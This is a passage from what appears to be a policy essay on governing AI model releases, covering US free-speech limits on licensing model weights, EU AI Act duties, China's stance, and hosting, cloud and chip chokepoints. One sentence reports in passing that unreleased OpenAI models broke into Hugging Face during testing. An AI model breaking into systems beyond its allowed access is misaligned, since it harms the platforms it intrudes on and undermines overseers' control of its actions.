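A ban on a paper about training methods would therefore probably be the hardest to defend in court, and a rule about weights would be easier. Legion's lawyers also made a free-speech argument for hosted access. A separate law on economic sanctions protects "informational materials", and they argued in their complaint that Fable and its answers qualify.

Vagle recommends giving any licensing system for weights First Amendment safeguards, whether or not courts require them. The judges in *Bernstein* wanted clear standards, a prompt decision and judicial review. In June, Congress had to ask the Commerce Department what its standards and timetable were. Vagle's advice is good even for people who care only about security, because judges would have less reason to strike down a system with these safeguards during an emergency. Such a system would also be harder to use against a company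 that had merely annoyed the government.

### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates what a developer puts on the European market, wherever the developer is based. It exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as most research and testing before a model reaches the market. Publishing a paper on a new training method creates no duties under the Act. The exemption for early testing is riskier. OpenAI's models were unreleased when they broke into Hugging Face, and a developer in that position could argue that the Act didn't cover the test. However, tests in real-world conditions don't qualify for the exemption.

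Publishing a model's weights usually counts as putting the model on the market, even if it is free. Developers of open models get a partial exemption if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. They don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data.

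This exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model does so if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American rule. Whether the model is open or closed, its developer must run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or order a recall, though once the weights have been published, a recall can do little more than make the developer delete its own copy.

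China's position is less settled. President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries should "encourage open source and openness", and many observers took this as approval for releasing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi next called for AI to stay secure and controllable. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI likewise gives development and security equal emphasis. Webster concludes that the government wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them.

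The Chinese government could certainly stop companies from releasing weights, so it must have considered the releases so far acceptable. They have brought Chinese technology into products around the world and put pressure on American companies' prices. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the government's position, because internet users in China face identity checks and surveillance whichever model they use. Cyberattacks on China seem more likely to change it. In August, Webster could point to tests showing that the best Chinese models were well behind in hacking. Since then, Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Mythos 5 in such tests, and Moonshot still published the model's weights.

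| | Open weights | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No export licence; reportedly outside the federal review | Voluntary review, with export controls as a threat |
| European Union | Less paperwork, but full duties for systemic risk | Full duties for systemic risk |
| China | Allowed so far | Political censorship and monitoring of services in China |

American and Chinese rules are stricter about hosted models, which someone can still monitor and switch off, than about models with public weights. The EU's rules fit the danger better, because developers must test a powerful model even if they make its weights public.

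### What a state can reach after publication

No government can delete files from computers abroad, so if the United States banned a Chinese model, people elsewhere could still download it, and law-abiding Americans would lose access first. An essay in Just Security warns, as Hedlin does, that shutting down American open models would steer other countries towards Chinese ones. Another essay there argues that export controls on open models would do little about misuse inside the United States.

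Most people get and run models through a small number of companies. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls on published weights can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

| Chokepoint | What a government can do there | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting platforms, such as Hugging Face | Make them remove the file | Download it from a foreign site or a file-sharing network |
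| Cloud services, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Forbid them to run the model | Use a foreign cloud or their own machines |
| Chips | Limit who can buy enough to run the largest models | Smuggle chips, rent them or use a smaller model |

Removing a model's file from the main platforms does least to stop determined people. When someone leaked Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023, Meta got some copies taken down, but the file continued to circulate. MacCarthy compares a ban with gun control, which can make people safer even though some criminals evade it. A ban would make a dangerous model unattractive to ordinary companies and harder for casual users to find. That could prevent some opportunistic misuse, but it would hardly hinder a spy agency.

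Cloud services are a stronger point of control for very large models. Few people own the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, so most of its users depend on a company that does. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls that don't work, but accepts that companies providing access are often best placed to act against misuse. These companies could monitor customers for attacks without banning the model. Monitoring is less effective with small models, because an attacker can run them at home.

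The United States already restricts chip exports, but its rules depend mostly on who is buying. According to Baker McKenzie, exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with headquarters in China, even if the buyer is a subsidiary elsewhere. The rules do much less to control which models run on chips that other companies own. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. The government could therefore try to slow that spread by restricting use of this infrastructure, but American cloud companies would lose business and customers could move to foreign ones.

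The US government had used little of this power by the autumn. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", and there was talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. But Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on its export blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation. Listing a developer would mainly restrict what Americans could sell to it, and wouldn't by itself stop anyone from downloading its models. Zhou instead describes a mixture of technical defences against distillation, bans on government purchases and support for American open models.

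A ban at these chokepoints would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to investigate its break-in. A general rule against hosting Chinese models would make such a model harder for the next American victim to get, while a foreign attacker could keep using it. A narrower rule, covering only models that had failed a test for a specific danger, would avoid much of this harm. But testers would have to examine open models first, which the federal review reportedly doesn't do.

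Even a narrow American ban would leave the model's weights available elsewhere, so MacCarthy's main remedy is cooperation with China. The two governments already work together against online scam centres and child abuse networks, and as of August they were due to begin talks on AI safety in September. MacCarthy thinks the United States would have more to bargain with if it required every model to pass the same safety tests before being sold there. China might be willing to stop a release that threatened its own hospitals and banks, and it can act while the weights are still on a Chinese company's servers.
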